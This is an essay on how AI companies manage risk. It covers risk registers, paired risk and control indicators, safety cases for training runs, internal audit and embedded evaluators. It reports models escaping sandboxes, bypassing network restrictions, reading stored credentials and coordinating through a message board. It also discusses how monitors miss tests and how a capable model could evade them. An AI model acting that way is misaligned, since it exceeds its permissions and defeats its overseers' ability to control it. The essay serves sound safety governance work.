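The last item deals with a common weakness of separate reports, which is that the model changes between assessments. Quinn and colleagues suggest a review when a risk approaches its limit. An AI company would also want one when it trains a stronger model, gives a model a new tool, or finds that a safeguard has failed.

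Some combinations of risks need their own row. For example, Quinn and colleagues recommend that an organisation with one row for a website outage and another for a customer help desk outage consider adding a third for both happening at once. They also want organisations to keep an archive of risks that no longer seem relevant and to check it for any that return. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion as a risk category in 2025 and brought it back a year later, could have kept it in such an archive.

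### Pairing each risk with a control

A row can contain both kinds of evidence without showing whether the safeguards are good enough. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that connects two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator shows how well protections work, such as the number of jailbroken exchanges per month.

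The company pairs each danger threshold for its models with a required level of protection. When a model reaches a threshold, its safeguards must provide that protection. If they can't, the company must pause development until they do.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. Once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the model's capability, the strength of the protection, and the risk the company will tolerate determine the third. In practice, few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so a company can mainly adjust how capable a model it builds, which is awkward for a business that sells capability.

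Ideally, a regulator would set the tolerable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI companies have no such figure. Campos and colleagues suggest that companies set their own and divide it, as a budget, among the capabilities they want to develop. A company that wanted a much better coding model might allot more of the budget to cyberattacks, leaving less for everything else. A shared budget also makes it harder for three teams to each report "within limits" while their combined risk grows too large.

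Someone still has to work out how much danger a test score represents. One method is a Delphi survey, which collects experts' estimates through questionnaires. The company might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. It could then build a test from tasks of that kind, so that a high score would correspond to an estimated increase in real-world risk.

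Existing company policies use a looser version of this rule. OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group judge whether safeguards are adequate, and Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard stayed the same from one threshold to the next. A series of pairs would require more protection as capability rose between thresholds.

The numbers may not be very reliable. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand in enough detail how AI would cause many of these harms, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk below the limit. I think the approach is therefore most convincing for frequent, countable events, such as attempts by a model to leave its test environment. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, where a company has almost no past cases and may base a precise figure on a few experts' guesses.

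Campos and colleagues recommend that companies do most of this work before the final training run. Staff can write the rows, set the limits and forecast which thresholds the new model will cross. After that, they mainly have to measure the model and look for dangers they missed. This leaves time to build safeguards that take longer to develop, and the company chooses its limits before it has a finished model it is eager to sell.

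### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests of a model's hacking ability. In 1% of them, the model can find and use an unintended opening to the internet. In 30% of those cases, it attacks an outside system. The company should expect 30 attacks (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.30).

The company also has a monitor that stops 95% of attacks, which would reduce the number to 1.5. But the monitor covers only models in deployment, so the expected number during tests is still 30. The row might look like this:

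| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path to harm | During a hacking test, the model reaches the internet and attacks another organisation |
| Owner | Vice-president with authority over evaluations and test networks |
| Capability evidence | Attacks an outside system in 30% of runs with a usable opening |
| Safeguard evidence | Usable opening in 1% of runs; monitor stops 95% of attacks but does not cover tests |
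| Residual risk | 30 attacks per 10,000 runs |
| Limit | 2 attacks per 10,000 runs |
| Next review | 1 March |
| Early review | New model, change to the network or monitor, or any confirmed escape |
| Action | No more tests until the monitor covers them |

In separate reports, the evaluators would give the 30%, the network engineers the 1%, and the monitoring team the 95%. Each figure could be correct, and two of them sound reassuring. Estimating the expected number of attacks requires multiplying the first two and then checking whether the third applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both had gaps in their monitoring of tests before their 2026 incidents.

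Now suppose the company trains a stronger model that finds openings the old one missed, so the share of runs with a usable opening rises to 5%. The company should then expect 150 attacks, or 7.5 if it extends the monitor to tests.

The engineers' figure of 1% depends on the model as well as the network, because their last check counted only the openings that the old model could use. Nobody has changed the network, so they have no obvious reason to repeat the check. But a result in a capability report can still make a safeguards report out of date.

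Under the paired rule, the monitor must stop about 93% of attacks with the old model (1 − 2/30) and about 99% with the new one (1 − 2/150) to keep within a limit of 2 attacks. The existing monitor would be good enough for the old model if it covered nearly all the tests, but it would not be good enough for the new model even if it covered all of them. The company would have to improve the monitor, close more of the openings, or run fewer tests.

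Even this calculation may be too optimistic. A model that is better at finding openings may also be better at evading the monitor. If the monitor stopped only 90% of the new model's attacks, 15 would get through. The attacks might also come in a cluster. Engineers often reuse a test environment, so one mistake in its settings could affect a hundred runs in an afternoon.

A company that wants to avoid breaking into anyone's systems needs a limit much lower than 2. If attacks are independent, an average of 1.5 per 10,000 runs means about a 78% chance of at least one in that many runs. The company should also set the limit for a period of time as well as for a number of runs. Otherwise, it could double its testing, and so the expected number of attacks, without exceeding the limit.

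A real company would probably not know the 1% or the 30% before its first incident. The row would still be useful because the owner would have to write "unknown" where others could see it. The owner would also have to find out where the monitor ran. ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", so someone needs to test the monitor where the company relies on it.

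### How close AI companies come

Several companies already publish parts of a register, and Anthropic's Risk Reports probably come closest to a full one. But they come out only every few months, while Campos and colleagues want a register that is always current and open to every employee. Companies may well keep fuller registers internally, as many do for ordinary security risks, and would have good reasons not to publish them.

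Stelling and colleagues also expect companies to translate their risk tolerance into paired indicators of risk and control. The low scores they gave for defining a tolerance suggest that the limit would be the hardest column to fill in. A company could list its risks, their owners and its test results within weeks, but setting the limit would require its leaders to agree on a number for how much harm they are prepared to risk.

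### Risks that nobody has listed

A register can't include a danger nobody has thought of. A long, tidy list may even make matters worse if executives take it as proof that their staff have identified every danger.

Campos and colleagues propose open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new dangers without a fixed list of categories. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. A user could give it a stack of scientific papers, and it could learn from them how to help with a biological weapon, even if it hadn't learned this in training. The company might have considered only what the model learned in training. If testers noticed the new danger, they could add it to the register, and the company would have to reassess the risk.

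This helps, but red teams have limited time and imagination. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that missing factors are hard to detect with any method, including fully quantitative ones. A company could add a row for behaviour that staff can't yet explain, with an owner who has to investigate it. If someone found agents leaving each other notes, for instance, they could record it there before anyone knew whether it mattered. The register would still depend on people noticing odd behaviour and bothering to report it.

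### Ratings that put risks in the wrong order

Many registers rate risks with a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each square has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that matrices can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

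Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as at least marginal. The first leak therefore gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

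Matrices do particularly badly when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are unlikely. Cox finds that they can then be worse than choosing at random. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything below 0.5 "low", and the two scores add up to 0.75 for every risk on its list. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so it is rated low, though the product of its scores is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, though its product is only 0.065. Every low-rated risk on this list has a larger product than every medium-rated one, so the matrix ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

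Eight to Late (2009), a blog, notes that risk registers mixing frequent, minor risks with unlikely, severe ones are quite common. An AI company's register would probably include both frequent minor jailbreaks and a very unlikely pandemic.

A register doesn't need a matrix. The worked row above uses expected attacks, so a reader can see that 150 is five times as many as 30. In a matrix, both might fall under "likely" and the change wouldn't show. Quinn and colleagues include a matrix in their guidance but prefer quantitative methods where the data allow. Krisper would drop matrices altogether and replace ratings with ranges and probabilities that show how uncertain each estimate is.

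The simpler method has some merit. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, argues that matrices promote discussion, which can be more useful than the rating, and help a group finish its work on time. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them. Cox himself advises using caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind a rating.

A reasonable compromise is to use ratings to decide which risks to discuss first and figures to decide what to do about them. If a company has no good figures, it should give a wide range and explain how it arrived at that range. When Anthropic changed its rating for two threats from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether the estimated risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

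### Owners who understate their own risks

The owner of a risk has a reason to make it look small. In the worked example, filling in the row honestly would stop the owner's tests until the monitor covered them. Even a conscientious owner may be too optimistic, and Quinn and colleagues list overconfidence among the biases that distort risk estimates. Campos and colleagues write that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior leaders may receive only a small part of what they need to know.

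It is better to assign each row to someone who can act on the risk, for example by stopping a test or paying for a better monitor. An independent safety team may lack that power, and if it owned every row, the people who do have the power could treat the risks as someone else's problem.

Campos and colleagues keep ownership of risks with senior managers and have other people check those managers. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the managers' decisions but owns none of the risks. Internal auditors can examine any part of the company, and they report to a committee of the board.

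It can also help if the owner writes only the conclusion in each row, while the evaluators enter the test results and the monitoring team enters its own figures. A colleague who sees "30 attacks" beside a low rating can then ask for an explanation. The company should also keep old versions, so that an owner can't quietly raise a limit when a model exceeds it. These measures don't prevent several people from agreeing to understate a risk, particularly if they all want the same launch to go ahead.

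### A list of the company's weaknesses

A complete register would be very valuable to an attacker because it would show which dangerous skills a model has, which filters fail, and where no monitor is running. Separate reports at least avoid putting all of this information in one place.

Secrecy conflicts with the idea that every employee should be able to use the register. A company can reduce the conflict by splitting each row, so that all staff see the general path to harm, the owner, the status and the next review date, while details such as a working jailbreak or biological test results stay in a restricted record. The people who decide whether to accept the risk need access to both parts. The template from Quinn and colleagues already separates a short summary from the detailed notes, mainly to keep the register readable.

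Restricting access to the register can keep errors from being corrected. A junior engineer who knows that the monitor doesn't run on a certain network can correct the row only if the engineer is allowed to see what it claims about the monitor. A company that hides too much will recreate the separation between teams that the joint register was meant to reduce. It would be better to restrict instructions for causing harm and leave facts about monitoring coverage as widely visible as security permits.

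AI companies also have to consider what their own models can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into its research systems and read stored credentials. An agent that found the register could learn which of its actions nobody was monitoring. Companies should keep the register on systems that models under test can't reach, and include a separate entry for the risk that a model reaches it anyway.

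## Shared review and independent checks

A risk register collects the evidence, but somebody still has to read it and stop the work if necessary. In a shared review, a group must see the capability and safety findings together before work goes ahead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. A company can also use independent checkers, people inside or outside it who don't answer to whoever wants the work to proceed.

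### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, ran one of the earliest shared reviews. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had also agreed that a model reaching certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or use in a product. The review covered the model's capabilities as well as its safety and alignment, and the companies had used it for GPT-4.

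Microsoft reportedly gave the public access to GPT-4 without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. They found that Microsoft had quietly tested the model on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice. Al-Sibai's earlier article, *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, described evidence that Bing's AI was already running there in late 2022 and misbehaving, but this evidence didn't show whether the board had approved the test.

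According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, chief executive Sam Altman attended a meeting where he could have told OpenAI's directors about the test but did not. OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations.

If the reports are right, people at OpenAI knew enough to advise against the test, so this was not a silo in the usual sense. The joint board failed because Microsoft could start the test without it. A written rule requiring prior review is much weaker than a technical control, such as a system that serves the model to users only after reviewers sign off. OpenAI would have struggled to impose such a control on Microsoft, which already had a working copy of the model.

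The directors could have pressed Microsoft, or asked their own executives why the agreement had so little force, but only if they knew about the breach. If a joint body reports only to executives, the executives decide whether the directors learn that someone has ignored it. The body could instead notify both companies' directors automatically whenever a model goes into use without its approval.

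### Three lines inside one company

Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies govern themselves, suggests a more permanent arrangement in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). It comes from a model of risk management that is common in banking and divides the work among three groups:

- Researchers, engineers and product staff own the risks that their work creates and manage them from day to day.
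- Specialists in subjects such as risk, security and law advise those teams and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors.

The European code of practice assigns roles in a similar way.

The teams doing the work usually see the first signs of trouble. At OpenAI, on-call staff found the agents' message board in June 2026, and an auditor probably wouldn't have found it sooner. But these teams tend to judge what they see by their immediate task, and they have trouble spotting gaps between their own work and other people's.

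Specialists are better placed to find that sort of gap. If one of them had compared a list of every place where OpenAI ran its most capable models with a list of every place where its monitors ran, they would have seen that the cyber evaluations weren't monitored. Some employees do seem to have noticed a problem of this kind. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that staff emailed concerns that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. As the headline suggests, specialists who find a gap may still lack the power to close it.

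An ethics team's place in the company affects how much power it has. In Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an ethics team at Twitter, says hers was an engineering unit within the core product group. She thinks this works better than a separate policy or research arm, whose members have to be "invited to the product table". But being close to the product didn't protect her team, which Twitter dissolved after Elon Musk bought the company.

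Internal auditors are most useful for checking whether safeguards exist where the company believes they do. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms. An auditor could have asked for a list of every way people accessed the models, then tested the classifiers on each one. This takes patience and access more than expertise in biology. An auditor would probably be little help in discovering that a new model can hide its abilities, because there is no procedure for that yet which the auditor could check.

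Schuett makes a fuller case for such auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He argues that they could identify ineffective risk management practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. This last problem may be the hardest to overcome, since few people know both how to audit a company and how a large training run works.

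The directors also have to understand what the auditors tell them. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined its nonprofit board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano wrote a day later that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI evidently did not appoint him to reassure people. However, he is only one director, and he is a non-voting observer on the board of the company's commercial arm.

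### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and it has to persuade reviewers before work goes ahead, whereas auditors mostly check work that is under way or finished. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI models, so a company would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to release.

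Such an argument has to combine evidence about capability and safety. For example, nobody can show that a sandbox will contain a model without saying how good that model is at breaking out.

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models bypassed its network restrictions, OpenAI proposed using this approach for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" because OpenAI doesn't yet know how to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

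卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives a detailed account of the proposal. The argument has to cover three subjects:

- **Alignment:** training is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave. Staff and AI agents look for flawed exercises in which the model could earn a high score by cheating, and track whether it acts differently when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** the model can't get out of its sandbox or the infrastructure around it. Testers keep attacking both, and the company stores records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
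- **Monitoring:** live monitors catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants testers to attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model itself, so the containment evidence should keep up with the model's abilities. The company also wants to stop automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out of its reasoning, and monitors would lose much of the information they rely on.

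Once staff have written the safety case, a colleague looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

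This is a stricter design than the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The dissent report is a particularly good idea because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. But if TNW is right that OpenAI moved safety into its research organisation in July, all three leaders may belong to the same part of the company, which would make their vetoes less independent than they look. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says he would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power doesn't sit at a single level of management.

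### When one claim fails

A hypothetical run shows why reviewers need all three claims at once. Suppose a model goes through a million training exercises and tries to reach the internet in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 times in total. The sandbox stops 99% of these attempts, so one gets out, and the monitors catch 90% of escapes before they cause harm. The company should expect 0.1 uncaught escapes (100 × 0.01 × 0.10), which is below its limit of 0.2, so the leaders approve the run.

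A week later, an engineer finds a network setting that would let half the attempts through. The alignment tests and the monitors' catch rate have not changed, but the company should now expect 5 uncaught escapes (100 × 0.50 × 0.10), 25 times the limit. To continue without fixing the setting, it would need monitors that catch 99.6% of escapes, or a model that makes 4 attempts instead of 100. Neither is likely by the end of the week, so the sensible decision is to stop.

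OpenAI's guidelines call for the same decision. They require the company to have a plan to pause all affected training immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. The engineer doesn't have to show that the model has used the flaw. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle's managers expected engineers to prove that the foam had made Columbia unsafe.

The real calculation would be less simple because the three claims are not independent. A model skilled enough to find the network setting may also be better at hiding from the monitors. Reviewers may also let a strong claim make up for a weak one when they shouldn't. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring worked well but its containment did not. OpenAI stopped the work, though someone could have argued that fast detection made the gap in containment tolerable.

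Mowshowitz criticizes how the guidelines treat attempts. He would count a misalignment incident whenever a model intends or tries to misbehave, even if something stops it. If one of 100 escape attempts succeeded, a company that counted only escapes would record one incident and overlook the other 99 attempts, which are better evidence of the model's alignment.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's separate safety reviews have to cover internal use and release. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, which is simpler than most of the guidelines and may well prevent more harm.

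Some critics doubt that the pace of AI development should depend on safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a version of this approach in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. He objects that deployment isn't the only danger, since thieves could, for example, steal a company's research insights and use them in their own model. OpenAI's proposal also covers training, which partly meets this objection, but its three claims are about the model's behaviour and don't cover theft by people.

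His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with a stamp of approval. This is a good reason not to treat an approved safety case as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to avoid writing one, because a company without a convincing argument would otherwise rely on an unconvincing, unwritten one.

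### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it with an employee's level of access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

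- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

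OpenAI has disclosed more about Apollo's terms than a company usually reveals about its auditors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their overseers, that strong tests can't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

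The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence for the team's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge. The team can publish what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

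These terms protect the assessors' findings better than their access to the company. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo needs to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company hasn't approved. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

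The July incident suggests Von Arx has a point. The on-call staff who knew the most important facts had seen the message board and decided it wasn't urgent. An evaluator who met only approved contacts might never have heard about it, because those contacts might not have known either. Someone who could read the staff's messages would have had a better chance, but would have had thousands to get through and no reason yet to look for the one that mattered.

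Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out its own pledge. In a follow-up essay, Amodei set out five elements he thinks any effective AI law should contain at a minimum. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's underlying assumption that careful operation can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

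### Promises, laws and lawsuits

OpenAI links its evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, this is close to Schuett's model, except that the auditor is external rather than internal.

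The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also seems to commit the companies to less than they had already promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord, but he is uneasy that the company cited the accord in November without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, whereas California's law requires none. Until the Illinois audits begin, companies will mostly decide for themselves which outsiders to admit and what to show them.

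A lawsuit is the main exception, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Although a court may reject these allegations, the case could show who at OpenAI read which warnings. Neither an accord nor a voluntary assessor can guarantee that information, but a lawsuit could provide it only long after the harm.

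### Who can stop the work

These designs differ most in whether the people who see the evidence can act on it.

| Design | Do reviewers see both kinds of evidence? | Who can stop the work? | Who picks the reviewers? | When does review cost time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Yes | The board, if both companies respect it | Microsoft and OpenAI | Before a first release or use in a product |
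| Internal audit | Yes, with full access | Directors or executives, after the auditors report | Ideally the board of directors | Mostly while work continues |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | Yes | Any one of several senior leaders | OpenAI's management | Before a run, and whenever new evidence undermines the case |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Partly, depending on the task | OpenAI | OpenAI | While work continues |

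The safety case seems to be the strongest approach for the power to stop work, and internal audit for the choice of reviewers. A company could use both by having auditors check whether the evidence in a safety case is real. OpenAI's guidelines allow for this by giving auditors enough access to verify that evidence.

None of these designs is safe from capture, in which reviewers come to serve the people they are supposed to check. This can happen without bribery, because an outside assessor may want to be invited back and an employee may want a promotion. Apollo's right to explain redactions is a useful protection because it means OpenAI can't remove evidence without readers finding out.

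Capture can also happen through the standards. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Shared standards would make reviews easier to compare, and these companies know more than most about what is practical. But if they also control the body, they will write the rules others use to judge them.

Adding reviewers can dilute responsibility. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. But if each relies on the other two and reads less carefully, each reviewer's chance of noticing it might fall to 20%. All three would then miss it about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), slightly more often than one careful reviewer would. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards similarly found that the three lines model had given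 many banks a false sense of security and blurred who was responsible for what.

Giving reviewers different questions helps. At OpenAI, for example, the head of safety could sign off on the alignment claim and a security chief on containment, while one named person remained responsible for the conclusion. Without that person, separate signatures would bring back the problem of separate reports.

There is very little direct evidence from AI companies about which design works best. Outsiders know about the Deployment Safety Board's failure only from journalists' accounts, and some of those facts are in dispute. OpenAI proposed its training safety cases only in late September 2026, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Outsiders also hear more about reviews that failed because companies seldom announce that a review has stopped something, though GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception.

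The time a review takes is just as hard to measure. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses in 2026 were for repairs after failures, and a routine review should take less time. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays also affected safety research, so the company moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

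A company in a hurry can also shorten its reviews to fit them in. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that it moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human mistakes, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. By November it had also accepted that its new requirements were slowing its releases, which would give whoever writes the next safety reports more time.
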